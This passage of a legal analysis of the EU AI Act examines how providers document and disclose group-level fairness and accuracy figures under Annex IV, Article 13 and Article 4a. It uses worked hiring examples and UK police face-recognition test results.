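Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the lack of quantifiable fairness metrics and argue that the ambiguity creates a liability risk that would deter investment. They propose a public dashboard where vendors would display several metrics, with filters for protected characteristics and a flag showing whether an outside body had audited the figures. Annex IV, by contrast, lets providers choose the metrics and does not require them to publish the technical documentation.

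The proposal by Teodorescu and colleagues also shows why a file should give formulas as well as names. It defines "equalized odds" as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates, where the false negative rate is the share of suitable people whom a system rejects. These two rates add up to 100 percent, so if one is equal across groups, the other is too. The usual definition, which Grazioso and colleagues follow, combines the true positive rate with the false positive rate. A provider that used the proposal's definition would not check whether its tool shortlists unsuitable people from one group more often than from another.

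Point 4 ought to make providers justify such choices, but its wording may be too narrow. It covers "performance metrics", and performance in the Act relates only to the system's intended purpose. A vendor could argue that it has to justify only its measure of how well the tool finds good recruits, not its choice of fairness metric. Justifying both would be safer, because Article 11 requires the whole file to demonstrate compliance.

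### A hiring test with two groups

The choice of metric can greatly affect how groups compare, as an invented example shows. A company tests a CV-screening tool on 1,000 past applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Experienced recruiters have judged every applicant suitable or unsuitable, and the tool decides whom to shortlist.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and shortlisted (true positives, TP) | 320 | 48 |
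| Suitable but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 80 | 12 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted (false positives, FP) | 80 | 28 |
| Unsuitable and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 320 | 112 |
| All applicants | 800 | 200 |

Five common measures can be calculated from these counts. The last column lists the fairness metric that requires each measure to be equal across groups.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Fairness metric |
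|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 640/800 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% | Equal accuracy |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 320/400 = 80% | 48/60 = 80% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 80/400 = 20% | 28/140 = 20% | Predictive equality |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 400/800 = 50% | 76/200 = 38% | Demographic parity |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 320/400 = 80% | 48/76 = 63% | Predictive parity |

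A file that reported only accuracy would give 80 percent overall and for each of groups A and B. These figures would be true, would satisfy the narrow reading of point 3, and would show no gap between the groups. If the provider then chose true and false positive rates as its metrics for discriminatory impacts, the file would still show no gap.

Yet the tool shortlists half of group A and 38 percent of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.76, below the four-fifths benchmark used in American employment practice. That benchmark has no status under the AI Act. Among shortlisted applicants, one in five from group A is unsuitable, compared with more than one in three from group B. Recruiters who interview them may conclude that candidates from group B tend to disappoint, although the tool makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups.

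Equal accuracy can also hide unequal error rates. Suppose two other groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them suitable. In the first group, the tool rejects 20 suitable people and makes no other mistakes. In the second, it shortlists every suitable person and 20 unsuitable ones. Accuracy is 80 percent in both groups, but the tool shortlists 60 percent of suitable applicants in the first and all of them in the second. Grazioso and colleagues warn against using accuracy alone as a fairness metric for this reason.

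All these measures come from the same four counts. If a provider listed the counts for each group, an authority could calculate any of the measures, including those the provider had not chosen. The test logs should make this possible, but Annex IV does not expressly require counts by group. Under Article 11(3), the Commission can amend the Annex "in light of technical progress", so it might be able to add this requirement without new legislation.

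### Why the metrics conflict

The two groups in the example differ in their base rate, which is the share of applicants who are suitable. It is 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. The selection rate depends on the base rate as well as on the tool's errors:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The selection rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 for group A and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 for group B. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap between selection rates is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, multiplied by the difference in base rates. Here that is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool is useless because it shortlists suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate.

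Precision also depends on the base rate. Group B has fewer suitable people and more unsuitable people who could be shortlisted, so mistakes make up a larger share of its shortlist. Accuracy is equal in the example only because the tool correctly classifies 80 percent of both suitable and unsuitable people, so the proportion of each in a group doesn't affect accuracy. If the true positive rate were 90 percent in both groups, accuracy would be 85 percent for group A and 83 percent for group B.

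Researchers sort these metrics under three criteria. Independence requires equal selection rates, separation requires equal error rates, and sufficiency requires predictions to be equally reliable for each group, which includes equal precision. Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova published the best-known results on the conflict between separation and sufficiency in 2016 and 2017. Roughly, they showed that when base rates differ between groups, a tool that makes mistakes cannot generally have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions.

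The conflict was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. As Grazioso and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The tool's developer countered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true, because ProPublica compared false positive rates and the developer compared something close to precision.

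A provider might try to remove the gaps in the hiring example by changing the cut-off score for group B. The table shows two possible results, again with invented numbers.

| Group B, 200 applicants | Shortlisted: suitable + unsuitable | Selection rate | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 48 + 28 | 38% | 63% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
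| Lower cut-off, to match group A's selection rate | 55 + 45 | 50% | 55% | 92% | 32% | 75% |
| Higher cut-off, to match group A's precision | 36 + 9 | 22.5% | 80% | 60% | 6% | 83.5% |

Each change closes one gap and opens or widens others. With the higher cut-off, a suitable applicant from group B would have a 60 percent chance of being shortlisted, compared with 80 percent in group A. If the file reported only accuracy, the tool would appear to serve group B better, at 83.5 percent against 80 percent. The higher cut-off raises accuracy in group B because most people in that group are unsuitable, and a stricter tool correctly rejects more of them. If the groups differ by a protected characteristic, separate cut-offs could also amount to direct discrimination.

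No calculation can show which gap matters most. Grazioso and colleagues point out that equal selection rates and equal error rates reflect the viewpoint of the people being assessed, while equal precision reflects the viewpoint of whoever relies on the predictions. An employer that pays for every interview will care about precision, while a suitable applicant will care about the true positive rate. A provider that tunes its tool to equalise one of these measures, and so widens the gap in another, has made a trade-off that it should record under point 2(b).

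### The labels and the comparison

Accuracy, precision and both error rates depend on the recruiters' verdicts about who was suitable. If group B really contained 100 suitable applicants but the recruiters recognised only 60, the tool might shortlist 48 of those 60 and 8 of the 40 they overlooked, since it shortlists 20 percent of the people whom recruiters called unsuitable. Its true positive rate for group B would then be 56 percent, but the rate in the file would still be 80 percent for both groups.

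The selection rate does not depend on anyone's verdict, so it would remain at 38 percent for group B. The 12-point gap would then be a warning, because the two groups would have the same true base rate. Grazioso and colleagues consider equal selection rates a suitable test where the true outcomes are unavailable or unreliable. They add that a system with perfect predictions generally fails this test when the groups' true outcomes differ.

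Selection rates are hard to interpret because the result depends on which applicants are compared. Suppose 400 of the 800 applicants in group A hold a language certificate, but only 40 of the 200 in group B do. In both groups, the tool shortlists 70 percent of those with the certificate and 30 percent of those without it. The overall rates are then 50 percent and 38 percent, as in the example, even though there is no gap between the groups among applicants with the certificate or among those without it.

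The metric for this comparison is called conditional demographic parity. Whether satisfying it shows that the tool doesn't discriminate depends on whether the job requires the certificate, much as indirect discrimination depends on objective justification. If the certificate mainly distinguishes people born in the country from people who moved there, comparing selection rates separately for applicants with and without it hides the disadvantage. A provider that reports only the conditional figure should therefore also report the raw selection rates and explain why the qualification is relevant to the job.

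### Decisions with more than two outcomes

Many high-risk systems have more than two possible outcomes. A hiring tool may sort applicants into interview, reserve list and rejection, and an emergency triage system may assign one of several levels of urgency. The usual metrics are designed for two outcomes, so developers often merge categories before testing.

Merging outcome categories can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a tool invites 40 percent of group A to interview and puts 10 percent on the reserve list, while it invites 25 percent of group B and puts 25 percent on the list. It rejects the other half of each group. A test that compares only rejection rates shows no difference, although applicants from group A are 1.6 times as likely to get an interview.

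In a November 2026 paper, Grazioso and colleagues measured this effect on two public data sets. One was the Adult data on American incomes, which they divided into three classes by income and education. The other recorded whether students had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and looked for the largest difference between groups in the share of people the model placed in any one class.

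In the Adult data, the largest difference between men and women was 32 percentage points. It fell to 5 points when the researchers merged two of the classes to compare "low income and low education" with everyone else. In the student data, the largest difference between groups defined by both gender and international status was 48 points with all three outcomes, and between 27 and 41 points when two were merged. Across all the researchers' metrics, merging usually understated the differences, by up to 40 points, but sometimes overstated them.

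These results are a stronger argument against reporting a single convenient split than against two-outcome tests as such. In the Adult data, comparing "low income and high education" with everyone else showed the full 32-point gap in selection rates. A provider that ran all three splits and reported the largest gap would have found it. In the student data, the three-outcome figure was higher than for any single split because the researchers took the largest gap in each of ten test samples and then averaged those gaps. The class with the largest gap evidently varied between samples, which suggests that chance contributed to the result.

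Grazioso and colleagues also extended the impossibility results to cases with more than two outcomes. Equal error rates and equal reliability still conflict under fairly weak conditions, but equal selection rates and equal error rates can occasionally coexist even when the groups differ. For example, one group might have more excellent candidates and the other more good ones, with the same share of unsuitable people in both. A tool that treats excellent and good candidates alike could satisfy both criteria. The researchers consider such cases extremely rare in practice.

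The Act does not address whether a provider may merge outcome categories when testing for bias. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that a provider whose system has five possible outcomes may formally meet the duties to examine bias under Article 10 and document it under Article 11 with a two-outcome test. They argue that merging categories is a normative choice because it redefines the disadvantage that the test measures.

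### Small samples and intersectional groups

The true positive rate for group B is based on 60 people, because only the suitable applicants count towards it. If the company repeated its test with another 60, it would probably get a slightly different result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The Wilson interval is a common choice for percentages and is more reliable for small samples than the simplest formula.

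| Suitable applicants | Shortlisted | True positive rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |
| Group B | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| Women over 50 in group B | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |

The three rates are identical but support very different conclusions. For the women over 50, an intersectional group, the test cannot distinguish a tool that finds about six in ten suitable applicants from one that finds nine in ten. Even between groups A and B, the data are compatible with a real gap of roughly 10 points in either direction. A finding of "no gap" in such a file therefore means little more than that the test was too small to detect one.

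The selection rates are more precise because they are calculated from every applicant. The 12-point gap between groups A and B has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 20 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A test that is large enough for one metric can therefore be too small for another.

The Act sets no minimum sample size. Point 2(g) requires the provider to describe the "main characteristics" of its test data, which should include the number of people, but Annex IV does not expressly require that number for each group or a margin of error. To measure group B's true positive rate to within about 5 points, the provider would need roughly 250 suitable members of the group. At a base rate of 30 percent, it would have to test more than 800 applicants from group B, four times as many as it has.

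Leaving out small groups does not solve the problem, because a tool can treat every broad group equally and still disadvantage a combination of them. Suppose a tool shortlists 50 of 100 older men, 50 of 100 younger women, 30 of 100 younger men and 30 of 100 older women. The selection rate is 40 percent for men, for women, for older people and for younger people, but it is 30 percent for older women and 50 percent for younger women. Grazioso and colleagues cite work by Kearns and colleagues, who call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a particular result.

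To handle small groups, Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by the group's size. This reduces false alarms, but a severe disadvantage then counts for little if it affects few people, which is an uncomfortable compromise for a law concerned with fundamental rights.

Testing many groups can create false alarms. If a provider checks 30 intersectional groups at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and the checks are independent, it has a 79 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if the tool treats everyone equally. Teodorescu and colleagues warn that reporting on every combination of seven protected characteristics would require 5,040 scores, but that is the number of ways to order seven characteristics. There are 127 combinations, and more groups than that because each characteristic has several values.

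A careful provider would choose its groups before testing and report every rate with the number of people behind it and the interval. For the 20 suitable women over 50, it would say that the data are insufficient for a conclusion and explain how it plans to collect more. This plan fits naturally under point 9 of Annex IV, which requires the provider to describe how it will evaluate performance after the sale.

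### Who reads the file

The European Parliament and Council confirm in recital 43 of the Omnibus that self-assessment is sufficient for every use in Annex III except biometrics, so no one outside the provider has to read most of these files before the system is sold.

For AI in regulated products, the product law determines whether a notified body must be involved. Under recital 20, a product does not automatically need a notified body because it contains high-risk AI, and the manufacturer can still choose a procedure based on harmonised standards if the product law allows it. Some systems fall under both annexes. Software that triages emergency patients, for example, is an Annex III use and may also be a medical device. If it is, under recital 18, the provider follows the procedure in the device legislation, and a notified body may then read the figures by group before the product goes on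 sale.

After the sale, the main reader of the technical documentation is the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Under Article 74(12) of the Act as adopted in 2024, it can also access the training, validation and testing data where it needs them. It could then calculate selection rates or precision for each group itself, if the data still show who belongs to which group.

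Some technical documentation will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. As the European Parliament and Council set out in recital 31, the office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the model, with some exceptions. The office could therefore supervise a large model developer's hiring tool, while a national authority would still supervise a start-up's tool based on the same model.

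Bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can include national equality bodies, have indirect access. Under Recital 36, they send their request for documents to the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay. They also keep any power under other laws to ask the company directly. An equality body investigating complaints about a hiring tool could therefore obtain the figures for group B, if the provider has recorded them.

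Article 11 does not give rejected applicants or the employers that use the tool access to the technical documentation. The employers have to rely on the instructions for use.

### The simplified form for smaller companies

Smaller companies may provide the Annex IV information "in a simplified manner". The Act originally offered this option to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees, and the Omnibus extended it to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Companies in both categories must also meet financial limits. When it proposed the change, the European Commission estimated that extending the benefits for small companies would help 8,250 more businesses. Most companies in the EU are already small or medium-sized, so the simplified version could become the norm for many kinds of high-risk system.

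Article 11 allows these companies to simplify how they provide "the elements" of Annex IV, but it still requires the file to contain those elements "at a minimum" and lists none that they may leave out. The form might reasonably replace long descriptions with short answers or tables, but a form with no space for accuracy by group would be hard to reconcile with the text.

The Commission has to create the form, but Article 11 sets no deadline, and the Commission does not appear to have published the form as of early December 2026. It has made more progress with the questionnaire for deployers under Article 27. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft.

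A company that chooses the simplified option "shall use the form", so the option is of no practical use until the form exists. Until then, a start-up preparing for December 2027 has to work from the full Annex. It can get some help from national guidance such as the *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

When the Commission designs the form, the group figures it requires will matter more than the form's length. With a single box for "accuracy by group", the company in the hiring example can enter 80 percent for both groups. If the form instead requires the four counts for each group, the company has to enter only eight numbers, and an authority can use them to calculate every gap in the example.

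## Article 13: performance by group in the instructions for use

The instructions for use are the main document that a provider must give its customers. Article 13 requires them to accompany the system and to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". They cover what the system is for, how accurate it is, what risks its use involves and how staff should oversee it. Article 13(3)(b)(v) requires them to describe the system's limitations, including, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends deployers to use it.

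### What the clause leaves to the provider

The Act does not say who decides what is "appropriate". In practice, the provider decides before the sale, and an authority may disagree later. The decision calls for judgement, whereas some other lines in the same list apply "where applicable", which can be a question of fact, such as whether a system has features that help to explain its output. A provider might decide against group figures because its test included few older people, because customers might misread the numbers, or because the numbers look bad.

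Article 13(1) is the best guide to which of these reasons should count. It requires a type and degree of transparency that lets providers and deployers meet their obligations under Section 3, including those in Articles 26 and 27. Group figures are therefore appropriate whenever a deployer needs them to monitor the system or to assess its effect on people's rights. That should cover nearly every tool that ranks applicants or assesses claimants. If a sample is small, the provider can give the figure and say that the sample is small. Disclosure is more appropriate when the figures show that the system performs badly for a group.

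"Performance" relates only to the system's intended purpose, so it may not cover selection rates. The provider of the hiring tool that shortlists 50 percent of group A and 38 percent of group B could report only that the tool finds 80 percent of the suitable applicants in each group.

The word "specific" lets the provider choose which groups to report. It may also be unclear which people a deployer uses a system on. When police search a photo database for an unknown suspect, they use the system on the suspect, but a false match harms someone whose photo is in the database. A provider that read the clause literally could ignore the people in the database.

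### How the qualifiers entered the text

The European Commission proposed the clause in 2021 without "when appropriate" or "specific". The later versions appear side by side in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a working document for the last round of negotiations.

| Version | Wording on groups |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "its performance as regards the persons or groups of persons" |
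| Council, December 2022 | "when appropriate, its behaviour regarding specific persons or groups of persons" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Same as the Commission's |
| Draft agreement, November 2023, and final Act | "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" |

Both qualifiers came from the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate, and entered its text in 2022. According to the Council's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022), the first partial compromise stopped at Article 7, and France redrafted the later articles when it took over the presidency. The French draft of Articles 8 to 15, the Council's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), is dated 13 January 2022. The Council adopted its negotiating position, which included the qualifiers, on 6 December 2022.

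Parliament left the clause itself unchanged, but its version was no stricter than the Council's because it added "where appropriate" to the line that introduces all of point (b). That would have qualified even the duty to state what the system is for. By November 2023, the negotiators had marked the Council's "when appropriate" as ready for confirmation, and the clause was not among the twelve topics they still planned to discuss at political level.

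The final text rejected the Council's word "behaviour" and went back to "performance". This may have been worse for deployers, because "behaviour" would have covered selection rates more clearly.

### In the file but not in the instructions

Annex IV, point 3, does not include the words "when appropriate", so a group figure can be compulsory in the provider's file and optional in the instructions. For example, the provider of the system that is right about 95 percent of majority applicants and 60 percent of minority applicants might record both figures in its file. If it then decides that the 100 minority applicants in its test are too few for a reliable figure, it might put only the overall accuracy of 91.5 percent in the instructions, and its customers would not see the 60 percent figure.

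Annex IV also requires the file to include the instructions for use, so an authority could spot the omission, but only if it asked for the file.

The general rules on accuracy may help the deployer more than the clause on groups does. Article 13(3)(b)(ii) repeats the duty under Article 15 to declare the system's accuracy and metrics, and adds "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on the accuracy a deployer can expect. The mix of people a deployer assesses is such a circumstance. If half of an employer's applicants belong to the minority, the system in the example will be right 77.5 percent of the time, not 91.5 percent. A provider that knows both group figures also knows that its headline figure will be wrong for this employer. The duty in point (ii) also lacks the qualifier "when appropriate", which limits the clause on groups.

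Article 15(2), which was not in the 2021 proposal, requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. These could eventually make accuracy figures from different vendors comparable. The paragraph does not require the Commission to set a minimum level of performance for the whole population or for any group.

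### Can a provider stay silent about a known gap?

A provider that decides group figures are not appropriate may still breach Article 13(3)(b)(iii) if it knows that its benefits tool wrongly rejects disabled claimants twice as often as others. That point requires the instructions to disclose "any known or foreseeable circumstance", in normal use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Assessing disabled claimants with this tool looks like such a circumstance. The provider could hardly call the risk unforeseeable, since Annex IV requires it to list foreseeable sources of discrimination in the technical documentation.

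The drafting history supports this reading. Parliament wanted to limit point (iii) to circumstances that were "clearly known" or foreseeable, and the negotiators dropped "clearly". They also moved Parliament's request for examples of a system's limitations to recital 72, in the preamble. That recital describes the instructions as helping deployers choose the right system and understand its strengths and limitations. A welfare office cannot choose well between two tools if one vendor conceals a gap like this.

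A provider's lawyer would reply that the legislators listed group performance separately, in point (v), and required it only "when appropriate". That condition would have no effect if the general duty in point (iii) always required disclosure. The lawyer could add that a performance gap between groups is a property of the system, not a circumstance "related to the use" of it. The drafting history may also support this reading, since Article 9 of the 2021 proposal required providers to communicate any remaining risks to the user and the final Act omits that sentence.

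"When appropriate" could still have an effect, because a gap of one point between two age groups may not threaten anyone's rights, and the phrase would then decide whether the provider has to report it. Points (iii) and (v) also require different things, since a warning in words could satisfy the first, while the second concerns performance. The better view is that a provider must disclose a serious gap that it knows about, but may be able to do so without giving a number. No authority or court can settle the question until the high-risk rules apply.

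### A face-recognition test

A British test of a police system shows how much a description of performance can leave out when it gives no numbers. The AI Act does not apply to British police forces, so the system only illustrates what a provider in the EU might have to report.

Police across the UK use an algorithm made by Cognitec to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photos. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for example from CCTV. The algorithm scores how similar the picture is to each photo in the database and returns the best matches. The operator can set a threshold so that the algorithm returns only photos that score above it.

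In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reports its test of this algorithm. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers to search a database of about 180,000 custody images, split equally among six groups. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and the rest were police cadets. The true positive rate is the share of the 3,513 searches for volunteers in the database that found the right person. The false positive rate is the share of the 3,914 searches for volunteers not in the database that wrongly returned a candidate above the threshold.

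| Group | Volunteers | False positive rate at 0.8 (standard error) | True positive rate at 0.8 | True positive rate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% (0.9) | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% (2.2) | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% (2.6) | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% (0.3) | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% (0.1) | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% (0.0) | 98.8% | 90.5% |
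| Everyone | 401 | 2.7% (0.5) | 99.0% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm found nearly everyone who was in the database, whatever their group, but returned false candidates for Black women far more often than for Black men or white people. At 0.9, it returned no false candidates but missed more people. It missed Black volunteers most often, with a true positive rate of 87 percent, compared with 91 percent for white and 98 percent for Asian volunteers. Because the threshold determines which error is unequal and which group it affects most, a deployer can learn almost nothing from a group figure without knowing the threshold.

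The differences between ethnic groups are statistically significant at both settings, but their exact size is uncertain. For Black women, the standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 15 percent. If the laboratory had treated every search as independent, the range would have been less than half as wide. That would have been misleading, because about ten photos of the same woman provide much less evidence than photos of ten women. The ratio of the Black volunteers' rate to the white volunteers' rate would also be unreliable, because the white rate of 0.04 percent amounts to about one false match, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio enormously.

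The rates also depend on the size of the database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which covers a different company's system for scanning crowds, assumes that a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts, as long as false alerts are rare. The police database is about a hundred times the size of the test database, so at the same threshold, police searches could return false candidates much more often than the test did. CCTV images are also often worse than the volunteers' photos, which were generally clear.

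A false match can make someone in the database a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the submitted picture, so the risk to each group also depends on whose pictures are submitted. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 37 percent of top false candidates if each group had equal numbers of submitted pictures. If the mix of groups matched that of the people whom police arrested between 2020 and 2022, the share would fall to 9 percent, although Black women made up only about 1 percent of those arrests. Part of the gap between 9 and 1 percent comes from the test database, in which Black women were a sixth of the images. Without a threshold, their share of top false candidates would be 4 percent.

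The provider of such a system can measure its error rates, but only the police force knows whose pictures it submits. Both pieces of information are needed to estimate who will face false suspicion.

### A weak statement and an informative one

The public summary by the Home Office reports a true positive rate of over 99 percent at the setting police use. It adds that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to include some demographic groups incorrectly. The Home Office published the full test as well, so its readers could look up the details. A provider that adapted only the summary for its instructions might write:

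> In independent tests, the system found the right person in over 99 percent of searches. In limited circumstances, it may be more likely to return incorrect results for some demographic groups.

This gives a figure for the true positive rate, which hardly differs between groups at a threshold of 0.8, but none for the false positive rate, which differs more. It does not name the groups or the threshold. In the laboratory's test, the true positive rate was 99.5 percent at a threshold of 0.75 and 99.8 percent at 0.7, so both settings fit "over 99 percent". But the false positive rate for Black women was 39 percent at 0.75 and 72 percent at 0.7.

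The same test would support a much more useful statement:

> At a face-match threshold of 0.8, the system returned at least one false candidate in 2.7 percent of searches for people who were not in the database. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women (with a 95 percent range of about 5 to 15 percent), 0.4 percent for Black men, 3.0 percent for Asian women, 5.3 percent for Asian men, 0.1 percent for white women and zero for white men. When the person was in the database, the system found them in at least 98 percent of searches in each of these groups. At a threshold of 0.9, the system returned no false candidates, and it found the right person in 87 percent of searches for Black people, 91 percent for white people and 98 percent for Asian people. We tested the system with clear photos of 401 volunteers, including 60 Black women, and a database of about 180,000 images. We expect more false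 candidates with a larger database. We have no separate results for people of mixed or other ethnicity. All rates are for the system alone, before a trained officer has checked the candidates.

The statement is so short that a provider could not reasonably omit it to keep the manual concise. A police force could use it to choose a threshold, warn its officers and decide which results need a second check.

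Instructions that report "no significant difference" between groups should also give the number of errors. Otherwise, a provider benefits from having run a small test, which can miss a real difference. In the 2026 test, the National Physical Laboratory classed the crowd-scanning system as equitable at a threshold of 55, partly because the differences in false alerts between groups were not statistically significant. But only three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman) had triggered a false alert at that threshold, too few to show a difference even if one exists. At a threshold of 50, the differences were significant, and the laboratory classed the system as not equitable.

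The 2026 test also provided a good example of a circumstance that affects accuracy under point (ii). The system recognised 93 percent of volunteers on its best day, at Piccadilly Circus, and 84 percent on its worst, in Oxford Street. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in recognition rate between ethnic groups were not.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires deployers to use and monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. They must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

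Employers need a baseline to monitor how a hiring tool treats different groups. Suppose an employer notices that its tool has shortlisted 38 percent of one group and 50 percent of another. If the instructions give the same rates from the provider's tests, the employer knows that the tool is working as it did before the sale and can consider whether the gap is justified. If they give only an overall accuracy of 80 percent, the employer cannot tell whether the gap is normal, a fault or a result of its own job advertisement. The employer could run its own tests, subject to the rules on sensitive data in Article 4a.

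Providers may also discover a performance gap between groups after the sale. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and, where applicable, inform deployers. Whether the gap triggers this duty depends on whether the original instructions should have disclosed it, which is the same dispute over instructions that omit group performance.

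The British case shows how long test results can take to reach the regulator and the public. The Home Office upgraded face recognition in the police database in 2021, and the government commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. In *Police* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister, Jones, said the Home Office had commissioned it "as the provider of the system", which corresponds roughly to the provider's role under the AI Act. The results became public in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

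Deployers who know about a performance gap may not act on it. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Article 26 might not have stopped them, because it requires deployers to follow the instructions but does not require them to choose the permitted setting with the smallest gap. A provider that wants to rule out a low threshold has to say so in the instructions. The Home Office says that trained staff check every match, and that it has bought a new algorithm that police can use without significant differences between groups.

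### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers, such as public bodies, lenders and some insurers, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool does not have to do this. The employer may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and Article 26(9) requires it to use the provider's Article 13 information for that assessment where applicable.

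The deployer must assess the risks to each affected group "taking into account the information given by the provider". For example, a welfare office might have 10,000 claimants, 1,500 of them disabled. If the instructions state that a fraud-detection tool wrongly flags 6 percent of disabled claimants and 2 percent of others, the office can expect to wrongly flag 90 disabled people and 170 others. Disabled people would then be about 35 percent of those wrongly flagged, although they are only 15 percent of claimants. If the instructions gave only an average error rate from the provider's tests, the office could roughly estimate the total number of mistakes but not how many would affect disabled people.

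During the negotiations, the Council's presidency suggested adding a sentence to Article 13 so that the instructions would support this assessment, according to the 2023 working document of the Council of the European Union. The final Article 13 does not include it. Beyond the general aim in Article 13(1), providers therefore have no duty to write their instructions with the assessment in mind, even though deployers must take the provider's information into account. The presidency also wanted a "light version" of the assessment, in which deployers would focus on risks the provider had not dealt with, but deployers cannot identify those risks if the instructions do not mention them.

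A public body has more influence before it signs a contract than after. It can make performance figures for each group a condition of the tender, specifying the groups, the type of error and the number of people in the test. In similar cases, Article 27(2) also allows it to rely on an impact assessment that the provider has already carried out, but that assessment may assume a different mix of claimants. As deployer, the public body has to update the assessment if it considers that circumstances have changed.

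### What the public can see

Article 49 and Annex VIII require providers of most Annex III systems to upload their instructions for use to a public EU database. Anyone could then look up a hiring tool and read its group figures, if the instructions contain any. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. A rejected applicant who learned the tool's name could compare its published error rates with those of rival products.

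Publication also gives providers a reason to leave the figures out. A provider might accept that its customers should know about a gap, but not want competitors and journalists to read about it. The phrase "when appropriate" lets the provider decide whether to include the figures it would most like to hide. It could send customers the detailed results separately, but Article 13 requires the information in the instructions themselves, so a separate document would be a doubtful substitute.

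Public authorities that use an Annex III system must also register their use, with a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. They must not use a system if its provider has not registered it as required. Banks and insurers send their assessments to the authority without publishing a summary. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has to appear in this database only if it is also an Annex III use. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

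For law enforcement, migration and border control, providers register their systems in a section of the database that the public cannot see, and they do not upload the instructions. A face-search system for police in the EU would fall under this exception. The Act would not require anyone to publish error rates like those the Home Office released in December 2025.

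## Article 4a: using sensitive data to measure bias

To calculate error rates by group, a provider needs to know who belongs to which group. CVs rarely mention ethnic origin or disability, so a vendor with thousands of past applications can still be unable to calculate selection rates by either characteristic. Asking applicants for this information raises a legal problem because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal commentary, noted that providers can hardly detect indirect discrimination without knowing people's protected characteristics, but that EU law had no specific exception for detecting bias.

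Proxies such as postcodes can disadvantage a group even when a provider leaves ethnic origin out of the data, an approach Ferrara calls "fairness through unawareness". A provider that does not know who belongs to the group will not notice the disadvantage.

Article 4a supplies the missing exception. It allows organisations to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

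### Which data are sensitive

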